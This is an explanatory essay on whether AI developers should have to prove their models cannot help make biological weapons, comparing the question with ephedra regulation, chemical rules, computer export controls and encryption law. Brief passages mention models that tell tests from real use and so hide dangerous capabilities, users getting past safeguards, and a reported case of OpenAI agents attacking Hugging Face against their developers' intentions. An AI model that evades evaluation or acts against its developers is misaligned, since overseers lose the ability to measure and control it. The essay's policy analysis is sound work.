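# Should AI developers have to prove that their models cannot enable biological weapons? The burden of proof compared with other dual-use tools

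## What would have to be proved, and by whom

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large collections of text and can answer questions and work through problems in almost any subject, including biology. A model that helps a student find out why a virus culture failed could also help someone grow a virus to hurt people. Tools with both legitimate and harmful uses are called dual-use. In the past few years, researchers and legislators have argued over what developers owe the public before releasing such a model. Some want the developer to show that the model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Others reply that nobody asks this of the makers of calculators, chemicals or laboratory instruments, and that nobody could show it anyway.

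This is an argument about the burden of proof, a term from the courtroom that packs several ideas together.

### The parts of a burden of proof

New York Courts' reference page for the public, *What is burden of proof?*, quotes the definition in *Black's Law Dictionary*. A burden of proof is a party's duty to prove a disputed claim. It is also the rule that decides which party loses when there is no evidence, or when "the answer is simply too difficult to find." The law article *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* distinguishes who must bring the evidence from how convincing it must be, but acknowledges that the line between the two is blurry.

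Applying the legal idea of a burden of proof to products requires three decisions. The first is whether the maker, a regulator, or the people who object must supply the evidence. The second is the standard of proof, which may be as modest as "reasonable care" or as demanding as near certainty. The third is the default, meaning whether the product may be sold while the question is undecided.

The default rule about who must prove what often decides the outcome. Ephedra, a plant stimulant, was once a common ingredient in American weight-loss supplements. Most supplement makers do not have to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before they sell. FDA says the law requires the federal government to prove that a product is unsafe. In June 1997, after reports of injuries and deaths, the agency proposed limits on dose and duration of use. Congress's auditors agreed in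 1999 that there was cause for concern but criticised the agency for relying on reports of individual bad reactions, and in 2000 FDA withdrew much of the proposal. FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) banned the supplements, with effect from that April.

The standard of proof was not especially high. The agency had to show that ephedra's known and reasonably likely risks outweighed its benefits, not that it had injured any particular person. Even so, the evidence stayed arguable for almost seven years, and the supplements stayed on sale throughout. If manufacturers had instead had to prove that the supplements were safe, the same studies and doubts would have kept them off the shelves.

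Legislators can reverse a default without new evidence about the product. Congress did so for new industrial chemicals in 2016. Before then, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2024), a company could start manufacturing when the review period ended unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk. Now the company must wait for the agency's determination. Disputes over new technology usually arise when there is some evidence but not enough to settle them, so the outcome depends mostly on the default.

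One reason to put the burden of proof on AI developers is their access to information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, in proceedings New Zealand brought over French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the party creating a threat may hold most of the information about it, so it makes sense for that party to do the proving. By analogy, AI developers should understand the threats their products pose before putting them on the market. The analogy is good but imperfect, because a developer knows its model better than any outsider does but may know little about weapons.

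An equally old reason for moving a burden the other way is that the evidence demanded may be impossible to produce. Lawyers call such a demand a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof, and one traditional remedy is to make the opposing party prove its case instead. Whether AI developers face a devil's proof depends on exactly what they have to prove, and public debate tends to conflate the different claims they might be asked to prove.

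### Three claims that sound alike

A developer might claim that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, that the model adds no more than a stated amount to what people can already do, or that the developer took reasonable care to prevent such help. These claims need quite different evidence, even though headline writers would summarize all three as "the company says its model is safe."

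The claim that a model "cannot help" is a universal negative. It covers every user, every phrasing of a question, every stage of the work, and every piece of software that someone might later connect to the model, so no finite number of tests can prove it, though one counterexample would refute it. Suppose testers ask a model 3,000 dangerous questions, drawn at random from everything a malicious user might ask, and get no useful answers. If *p* is the true rate of useful answers, the chance of seeing none in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so the testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. This is good evidence, but it still allows for up to about a thousand useful answers in a million attempts. More testing lowers that limit but never brings it to zero. Real attackers also repeat whatever seems to be working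 instead of choosing questions at random, so their success rate could be higher than the tests suggest.

The claim that a model cannot enable biological weapons, taken literally, is probably false of any useful model. A model or textbook that could give a would-be weapon maker no help at all could not teach undergraduate microbiology either. Critics who say the claim is impossible to prove are right about this literal version.

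A claim of limited uplift can be tested because it specifies a group of people, a task, an alternative to the model, and a limit on how much better people do with the model than with the alternative. Testers can run the comparison and check whether the difference stays under that limit. Some uncertainty will remain, but standard statistical methods can quantify it.

A claim of reasonable care is about the developer's conduct. The evidence is a record of what the company tested, what it found, which protections it installed and what other careful companies were doing at the time. Courts have long experience judging such claims, and a 2024 California bill used the phrase "reasonable care" for AI developers. However, a developer may take reasonable care and still release a dangerous model, and a model may turn out to be harmless even though its developer was careless.

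### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than similar people do it with a stated alternative. In a trial where people either succeed or fail, it is the success rate with the model minus the success rate with the alternative.

Measured uplift depends as much on what a model is compared with as on the model itself. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that an early classroom exercise on biorisk gave students language models but had no comparison group with ordinary internet access. Such an exercise can show that a model provides information, but not that it provides anything a search engine would not. The choice of baseline also gives developers some control over the result, since a developer who compares a new model with last year's models will usually report less uplift than one who compares it with the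 internet alone.

Small trials can also find no significant uplift without showing that uplift is small, and people on both sides of the argument confuse these two findings. In an invented example, 10 of 100 people succeed at a task using the internet, and 15 of 100 succeed using the internet and a model. The measured uplift is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +14. A researcher would correctly report no statistically significant uplift, but the data are also compatible with a model that more than doubles the success rate. The result would therefore fail to meet the burden of proof whether critics had to show harm or the developer had to show that uplift was below, say, 10 points.

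Peppin and colleagues define marginal risk, a broader concept than uplift, as the increase in risk from a model relative to the tools people already have. Uplift is measured on a task, so using it to estimate the added risk of real-world harm requires further assumptions. A biological weapon requires materials, practical skill and a means of delivery as well as information. As Peppin and colleagues stress, information is typically an early stage in a long chain, and nobody is harmed unless someone completes the remaining stages.

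Suppose a model raises a person's chance of completing the planning stage from 20% to 40%, while the chance of completing all the later stages stays at one in 10,000. The overall chance doubles, from 2 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. Whether that matters depends on how many people would try and how many others might die, and an uplift trial measures neither. The same calculation can also weaken a developer's case. A model that raises the chance of success by half at each of four stages raises the overall chance about fivefold, though a tester looking at any single stage would see only a moderate effect.

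### Lacking a capability, or having it behind safeguards

A developer can argue that its model is safe because it does not know enough to help someone make a biological weapon. Specialists call this an inability argument. If the model does know enough, the developer can make a safeguards argument, which is that something stops the model from helping, such as training to refuse, filters on questions and answers, monitoring of accounts, or limiting access to people whose identity the company has checked. Either argument can be set out in a safety case, a structured written argument that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explores for the most advanced systems.

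To support an inability argument, testers should remove the safeguards, try hard to get dangerous help out of the model, and fail. A refusal is not evidence of inability, because the model may still be capable of giving that help. To support a safeguards argument, testers leave the safeguards in place and attack them.

The arguments also fail in different ways. An inability argument fails when testers missed something or when someone finds a better way to draw out the model's capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A safeguards argument fails when someone gets past the protections or obtains a copy of the model without them. According to the report, safeguards have improved but remain imperfect. As models learn more biology,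 the inability argument gets harder to make, and developers have to rely on their safeguards.

### The official assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to an official international view. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations, and its evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not cover later models.

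The assessment is fairly clear that AI systems match or exceed experts on many benchmarks (standardised tests) of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one study it cites, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That result bears on the old reassurance that models know only what is in books, because troubleshooting draws on experience that people normally gain in the lab.

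Bengio and colleagues find "substantial uncertainty" about the real-world risk. Some of the experts they cite hold that equipment, regulated materials and complicated procedures are still serious obstacles for novices. Trials that might resolve the uncertainty have given mixed results and are hard to run. Testing directly whether a model helps people make a weapon could violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the results might spread dangerous information. Researchers therefore often test harmless tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and have to guess how well these represent making a weapon. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

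At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access. By October 2025, an update in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* series (2025) said preliminary evaluations suggested that AI could soon assist in developing biological weapons, though it called the evidence "limited and contested." During 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Being unable to rule out such help is weaker than finding that the models provided it, and much weaker than finding that anyone had used it.

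Given this same evidence, a rule that restricts a model only after proof of danger would probably have allowed these models to be released without conditions, while a rule that requires proof of negligible risk would probably have held them back.

### Five questions for any regime

Anyone who writes a rule for a dual-use tool has to answer five questions, whether the tool is a solvent, a DNA synthesiser, a medicine or a language model:

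1. **Who carries the burden?** It may be the maker, the seller, the buyer, the government, or someone who has already suffered harm.
2. **What must they show?** They might have to show that the tool cannot help, that it adds no more than a stated amount, or that somebody behaved with reasonable care.
3. **To what standard?** A plausible written explanation costs much less to produce than a controlled trial.
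4. **At what moment?** The duty can fall due before the maker builds the thing, before release, at each sale, or only after an injury.
5. **What follows if doubt remains?** The tool may go on sale, stay off the market, or go on sale with conditions such as vetted customers and monitoring.

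## The proposal that developers show safety before release

The most developed proposal for putting the burden on AI companies answers all five questions. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that before building or deploying a high-risk AI system, a company should have to show a regulator that it keeps certain risks below limits the regulator sets. The company would have to provide positive evidence of safety, not merely a lack of evidence of danger, and could not proceed if its evidence fell short.

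### A limit that the regulator chooses

Regulators would list the kinds of harm they worry about and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. Wasil and colleagues suggest, only as illustrations, 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens national security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons.

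The biological figure has no stated time period. If it applied to each model in each year, 20 models could together carry a risk of about 1 in 500 over ten years. If it instead covered the whole industry for those ten years, it would be 200 times stricter.

The proposal is inspired by the regulation of nuclear power. Designers of American reactors must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years, which engineers can estimate partly from the failure records of pumps and valves. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. It recommends adding a margin of safety, which in effect puts the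 burden of the uncertainty on the developer.

US nuclear regulators also use a figure of 0.1%, which Wasil and colleagues explain in a footnote means 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. It is easy to misread as the highest permitted chance of a fatal accident. An AI rule modeled on this figure would limit marginal risk, not the total probability of a disaster.

The developer would present both technical and operational evidence. Technical evidence covers how the model responds to prompts, what goes on inside it, and how the developer trained it. Operational evidence covers how well the company guards the model against theft, whether its staff take safety seriously, and how fast it could detect an emergency and withdraw the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a precedent for assessing staff attitudes. Its teams visit nuclear plants, read the procedures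 and interview the workers.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technical evidence did not exist in 2024. Models were highly vulnerable to prompts designed to defeat their training. Research on their inner workings had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and there were few formal guarantees for the most advanced systems. The available evidence came mainly from behavioural tests, which companies were already running.

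### Is it enough to test for danger?

In *Taking control*, whose first version was a contribution to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) argues that responsible scaling policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side by relying on tests for danger. Under these policies, companies voluntarily promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to take precautions if they find them. Miotti objects that this treats a model as safe until auditors show otherwise, whereas companies in other high-risk industries must show that their plans are safe even if nobody has found a danger.

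Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that the researcher Luca Righetti starts from the opposite assumption. He expects that policymakers will need to prove a model dangerous before they can justify anything as drastic as a pause, so he wants tests hard enough to persuade them. A model that fails an easy biology test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be a long way from helping a non-expert build a weapon. As models improve, more of them will pass the easy tests, and those results will not show whether the models are dangerous.

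Miotti's criticism fits later company policies less well. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" capability in biology must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. The developer then has to show that its safeguards are adequate, but only if testing has detected the capability. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

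Requiring developers to prove safety also has a serious problem, which Miotti acknowledges: "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety." If nobody knows how, the rule amounts to a moratorium on every model it covers. Miotti might not object to that, since the same paper calls for a global cap on the computing power used to train AI.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a less absolute way to meet the burden of proof. It has to show only that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case for a model that runs on the company's own servers with monitoring therefore does not cover the same model released as a free download.

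Six British industries use safety cases, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapt the method to advanced AI in *Safety Cases*. The developer begins with a claim about releasing a particular model, with particular protections, to particular users for a set time. It replaces the vague promise that nothing terrible will happen with a list of specific outcomes it must rule out. It then defends its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. Next, it divides the system into parts, argues that no part is likely to cause a listed outcome alone, and checks whether several parts could do so together. Developers can also assign a probability to each step and combine these into an overall estimate.

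An honest safety case lists what the developer does not know. Because the developer wants its product approved, Clymer and colleagues also recommend that someone write an opposing "risk case" for evaluators to read alongside it. Auditors would keep checking the safety case after release and withdraw approval if it was no longer valid.

Suppose a developer makes this invented claim about biological misuse: "For the next year, offering model M through our own website adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a major biological attack." The threat scenarios might include a novice who wants guidance throughout, a trained biologist who is stuck on one problem, and a thief who copies the model. As an inability argument, the case would run roughly like this:

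1. Testers have identified the ways someone could use M to bring about an attack if it had no safeguards.
2. They have devised harmless tasks that a model would have to manage before it could help in any of those ways.
3. M fails these tasks, even after extra training in how to do them.
4. The extra training would have brought out the ability if M had it.
5. M will not gain the ability during the year, whether through updates or through new software that people connect to it.
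6. The testers are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to misuse M. *(Weakest link.)*

Clymer and colleagues single out the last step as hard to justify, because testers are unlikely to think of everything, especially every way of combining the model with other software. A model's failure at many tasks is weak evidence of safety if the testers left out the one that mattered. In biology, performance on harmless tasks is also an unreliable guide to a model's ability to do real weapons work.

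A safeguards argument begins by conceding what the inability argument denies:

1. M could help with an attack if it had no safeguards.
2. M refuses dangerous requests, filters catch most of what it fails to refuse, and staff close suspicious accounts.
3. Specialists attacked these protections and got too little help to matter.
4. The company would notice a new way around the protections and close it before anyone could make much use of it.
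5. Nobody can copy M and run it without the protections.
6. Users will not outdo the specialists once M is on sale. *(Weakest link.)*

Testers would struggle more to match attackers' effort than to imagine their methods. If 40 specialists each spend 250 hours attacking M, they spend 10,000 hours in total. If M has 100 million users and one in 10,000 of them spends ten hours trying to get past the protections, those users spend 100,000 hours, and they can share what they learn. However, if step 6 fails, the case may still hold because of step 4, since the company can repair protections on its own servers. The inability argument has no such backup, so if M turns out to be able to help after all, there may be nothing in place to stop it.

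Neither list is enough to establish the probability of attack in the claim. The tests measure success at tasks, and estimating that probability from their results takes the further assumptions that any estimate of marginal risk requires.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI endorsed the method for part of its own work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for mandatory safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run." Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

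OpenAI's guidelines do not cover release. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning and are meant to prevent AI agents from acting against their developers' intentions, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes a review in which several of the company's own senior managers would judge a training run, and any of them could veto it.

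According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November and acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It had also signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement these measures. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms give the assessors some internal access but limit what they can publish. One of them, Apollo Research, cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

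OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since gone further. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes their proposal that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. This is close to affirmative safety in who must provide proof and when. However, it does not specify how anyone would enforce the thresholds or what governments would do, so it is unclear who could stop a company whose evidence fell short. None of these statements commits OpenAI to proving anything about biological weapons in particular.

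### The case for putting the burden on developers

Whether the proposal seems reasonable depends heavily on which industry one thinks AI resembles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider comparisons with electricity and ordinary software inadequate and prefer nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Critics of placing the burden of proof on developers instead compare AI to motors and calculators. An analogy can suggest a rule, but the debate rests mainly on four more direct arguments.

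Developers know their models best, as the earlier discussion of Judge Weeramantry's dissent suggested. Outsiders often cannot check even simple figures. InfoCom reports that when OpenAI published a history of its models' scores on a basic measure of text prediction, the numbers came from internal code and third parties could not verify them. This gap in knowledge is a good argument for making developers hand over information, but a weaker one for making them prove safety, since a regulator with full access could assess the evidence itself. Developers also have a conflict of interest when they design tests that might block their own products, which is why researchers recommend outside evaluators.

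Developers are also well placed to reduce the risk at low cost. A filter on a popular model covers every user at once, while the public's alternatives are measures such as vaccine stockpiles and hospital beds. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring requires about 20% more computing for the work it covers, on top of significant research delays. Those measures target cyberattacks and runaway agents, and a biology filter might require much less computing and delay. The comparison should also include companies that sell synthetic DNA, which may be able to block some attacks at even lower cost.

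A developer earns money from a release while other people bear most of the risk. This gives it an incentive to underestimate the risk, which justifies an outside check. But other people also receive most of the benefit. A patient whose treatment arrives a year early, for example, pays the AI company little or nothing. A developer that bore all the losses from accidents but received only a fraction of the benefits could therefore end up too cautious.

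The reason to require proof *before* release is that the harm could be irreversible. The FDA could leave ephedra on the market while injuries accumulated and then ban it. With a contagious pathogen, the first unmistakable evidence might be an epidemic. OpenAI gives special attention to risks that are severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", and a biological attack could meet all of these criteria. Withdrawing a model from a company's servers after an attack would stop it from giving further help, but would not stop the pathogen from spreading.

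### The case against

The objection that nobody can prove a negative does not logically apply to a numerical limit on risk, but a practical version of it does, because nobody can currently verify that a risk is below 1 in 100,000. *Safety cases for frontier AI* makes a more modest demand, that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Any competent company can meet that demand, which makes the proposal attractive but also weak. The standard needs to be one that some models would fail and others could pass, and nobody has yet shown where to set it.

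Another worry is that the requirement would favour large companies, because specialist testers and outside audits cost much the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from being put at a competitive disadvantage, though a sceptic would add that they might also reduce the competition OpenAI faces. How serious the problem is depends on the threshold at which the rule applies. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements with thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 computing operations in training, a ten-thousandfold range. The lowest would cover many small developers, while the highest would cover only companies that can easily pay for the testing and audits.

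Attackers can also turn to another model. If an equally capable one is available without safeguards, holding back the safer product mostly hurts legitimate users. This is a strong objection to a rule that binds only one company or one country, but it becomes circular when every company uses it. If five developers sell similar models, each can truthfully say that its own adds little risk while the other four are on sale. A rule that covers all five avoids this problem, though nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded.

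The most important objection is that delaying a model's release can also lead to deaths. A model that can help with virology may speed up work on vaccines and drugs, and the deaths of people waiting for a treatment matter as much as deaths in an attack. These deaths are harder to count, and regulators will not have to answer for them publicly.

### When is it worth withholding a model?

Delaying a model's release causes harm *B* but lowers the probability of an attack by *p*. If an attack would cause a loss *L*, the delay prevents an expected loss of *p* × *L*. By this calculation, the delay is justified when *p* × *L* is greater than *B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B*/*L*.

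For an invented example, suppose a six-month delay to medical research costs 1,000 lives and an attack would kill 10 million people. The break-even probability is then 1,000 divided by 10 million, or 1 in 10,000. Changing *B* and *L* by a factor of ten moves it a long way:

| Invented scenario | Lives lost to delay (*B*) | Lives lost in an attack (*L*) | Withhold if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
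| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Delay costs ten times more | 10,000 | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Delay costs ten times less | 100 | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attack ten times worse | 1,000 | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attack ten times less deadly | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Costlier delay, milder attack | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| Cheaper delay, worse attack | 100 | 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

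The probability, *p*, is no better known. The starting scenario favours withholding if the best guess of 2 in 10,000 is right, but favours release if the true figure is ten times lower. *p* would also be ten times lower if nine out of ten would-be attackers would use another model instead. Two reasonable people could disagree by a factor of ten about every number here, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

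A regulator who adopts a fixed safety limit without estimating the benefits of release has, in effect, assumed a figure for them. With 10 million lives at stake, for example, a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if delaying release would lead to about 100 deaths.

The calculation also leaves out a third option, which is to release the model with safeguards. In the starting scenario, where *p* is 2 in 10,000, release without safeguards leads to 2,000 deaths on average and withholding the model leads to 1,000. If safeguards removed 90% of the added risk and 5% of the medical benefit, the average would be 250 deaths, 200 from attacks and 50 from lost research. Most of the argument would then be about whether the safeguards really remove 90% of the risk. That is also hard to establish, but a developer can at least test its safeguards by trying to get past them.

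### Paying afterwards instead

Under a liability system, developers can release a product without first proving it safe, and victims can sue if it causes harm. The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to use their private knowledge of the model without a regulator having to extract it. Patients who could benefit from the product also don't have to wait while officials review a safety case. This may well be the better system for harms that are moderate and easy to trace.

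Liability works badly when the damage exceeds what a firm can pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that an early release earns a company $500 million, an attack would cause $5 trillion in damage, and the company could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. Judged against the full damage, release is worthwhile only if the added probability of an attack is below 1 in 10,000. But a company that considers only its own money would release the model at any added probability below 1 in 100. Raising the damages a court can award makes no difference, because the company still could not pay more than $50 billion.

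Victims would also have to show that the model made a difference. This could be difficult because the attacker might have succeeded without it and may have left no record of the conversations. A court might blame the attacker alone. Lawmakers could require developers to buy insurance, which would increase the money available to victims, but insurers can pay only so much and have no history of such claims to help them set a price. Because its own money would be at risk, an insurer would also want evidence that the model was safe before writing the policy, so the developer would still have to prove its case before release.

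## Calculators, computers and encryption

A pocket calculator can do a weapon designer's arithmetic. Its maker does not have to show that it is useless for designing weapons, and could not, because a calculator works the same way for every user. An AI developer might reasonably ask why it should have to meet a standard that calculator makers could not.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes the same argument about electric motors in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter opposing a California AI bill. The same kind of motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, Ng argues, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and everyone would lose blenders and dialysis machines. He wants regulators to regulate applications, not the underlying technology, because nobody can tell whether a blender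 is safe by examining its motor.

Ng credits the idea to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who explain it more fully in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They mainly argue that a model usually has no information about what its answers are for. A phishing email, which tricks people into opening a malicious link, can look just like an ordinary work email about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. The same goes for biology, because most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology.

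This is a strong argument against making developers prove that a model *cannot* help, but a weaker one against making them install safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that a company can review an account's whole history, where hundreds of questions may reveal a purpose that no single question would. They want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Ng's distinction is also less clear when a company sells a chatbot to the public, because the company then makes both the model and the application, or in his terms, both the motor and the blender.

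Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) add in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the uses of a general-purpose model have too little in common for one rule to fit them. The same model might screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents. A rule for all of these has to rely on something they share, such as the computing power used to train the model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to any particular harm. The US government applied this kind of rule throughout the 1990s, when it regulated computers by their speed.

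### Export limits on fast computers

American companies could sell a fast computer at home without a licence, but they often needed one to sell it abroad. Officials worried that foreign governments would use fast computers to design weapons or break codes. They set the licensing limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a rough measure of a computer's top speed.

In 1992, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. The government raised this to 1,500 in 1994, and from 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Close allies faced no limit, while sales to countries such as Iran and Iraq were essentially prohibited. In between were countries that the government considered a possible security risk, including China, Russia, India and Israel, which it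 called "tier 3". The limit for civilian buyers in those countries rose quickly:

| Year | Speed above which a sale needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000, first increase | 20,000 |
| 2000, second increase | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit in 2002 was almost a thousand times the one in 1992. The government kept raising it because ordinary computers were catching up. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, while the Cray supercomputer that engineers had used to design the F-22 fighter ran at 958. The Clinton administration promised to review its limits every six months, but considered even that too slow. Under a 1997 law, Congress had six months to consider some of the changes. A White House spokesman told the Arms Control Association in 2000 that decisions should "move as quickly as the market."

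Apple ran into this delay in 1999 with the Power Mac G4. The Independent's launch report gave a starting price of £1,099 and quoted Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, calling it "the first desktop supercomputer". GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, lists the G4's 400-megahertz chip at 2,469 MTOPS, above the 2,000 at which controls on tier 3 countries began. Intel's 733-megahertz Pentium III, at 1,710, fell below it. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported in October that the US government had "grounded" the computer and that an Apple director was not optimistic about a quick solution. Apple used the restriction in an advertisement that called Pentium PCs "harmless".

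The government did not ban exports of the Mac, though people who retell this story often say it did. To sell a G4 to a civilian in India, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department, and needed a licence only if one of four government departments objected. Sales to military buyers there did require a licence. In July, before Apple launched the machine, President Clinton had also proposed raising the 2,000 limit to 6,500. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) scheduled the change for January 2000, after Congress's six-month review period.

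Officials raised the limit because computers below the new one had become too common to control, not because they had concluded that the machines were harmless. According to GAO, the president reported to Congress that computers of every speed had military uses, and that it was impossible to set a speed below which those uses were insignificant. GAO complained that the report left out a legally required assessment of how foreign military use of the computers would affect American security.

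This history explains why nobody regulates calculators. They are useful to weapon designers, as were the slide rules scientists used to design the first atomic bombs. But everyone already has a calculator, so the marginal risk of selling another is close to zero, and restricting new sales would achieve nothing. Calculator makers never had to prove that their products were safe. A new AI model that is much more capable than anything else on the market doesn't qualify for this exemption when it is released, although it may a year later if equally good models are free to download.

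### What computer exporters had to show

An exporter had to provide evidence about the buyer but did not have to prove what the computer could not do. On the notification form, exporters gave most of the same information as on a licence application, including who would receive the machine and what they would use it for. The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that its standard application form took 45 minutes to complete by hand. The licensing exemption did not cover sales to buyers working on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and officials decided licence applications for those sales case by case.

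GAO found that between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved the export of 4,092 fast computers to tier 3 countries, and only 141 of them required a licence.

The checks sometimes failed. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence requirements and installed them at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Russia agreed to move them to a civilian computing centre only after two years of negotiations. Buyers could also link several permitted computers to get the power of a forbidden one. An AI developer that checks its customers would face similar problems, because people can lie about what they want a model for or divide a project between several accounts. However, the developer can watch how customers use the model and cut them off, whereas a computer exporter had to send someone to inspect the machine.

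### Encryption and free speech

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank payments and medical records, but also the plans of terrorists and foreign armies. Until 1996 the US government classified most strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Americans could sell it freely within the country but needed a State Department licence to export it.

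As with computers, weaker products were easier to export. In the early 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion (2^40) possible values, few enough for a powerful computer system to try them all. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key this way in three and a half hours, using about 250 university workstations. For a time, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover the keys.

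In 1994, the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export a textbook containing encryption source code, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Anyone abroad could have typed the code in from the book, but the department considered the disk more useful because its code was ready to use. The department was in effect judging uplift, although nobody measured how much time or skill the disk saved.

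Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish its source code. He challenged the licensing system in court in 1995, arguing that source code was speech protected by the Constitution. A federal judge agreed in 1996. In May 1999, an appeals court ruled two to one that the system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because officials could stop publication without facing firm deadlines or adequate court review.

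The ruling reversed the burden of proof. Under a licensing system, a person who wants to publish needs permission and is refused it if officials are unsure. American free speech law generally requires the government to justify stopping a publication in advance. If a court decided that releasing an AI model was protected speech, a law that made developers prove its safety first would be hard to defend.

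*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people sometimes suggest. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before that happened. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but neither case was about AI. The judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and said that not all software is necessarily expressive. It is much harder to argue that people exchange ideas through a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its answers.

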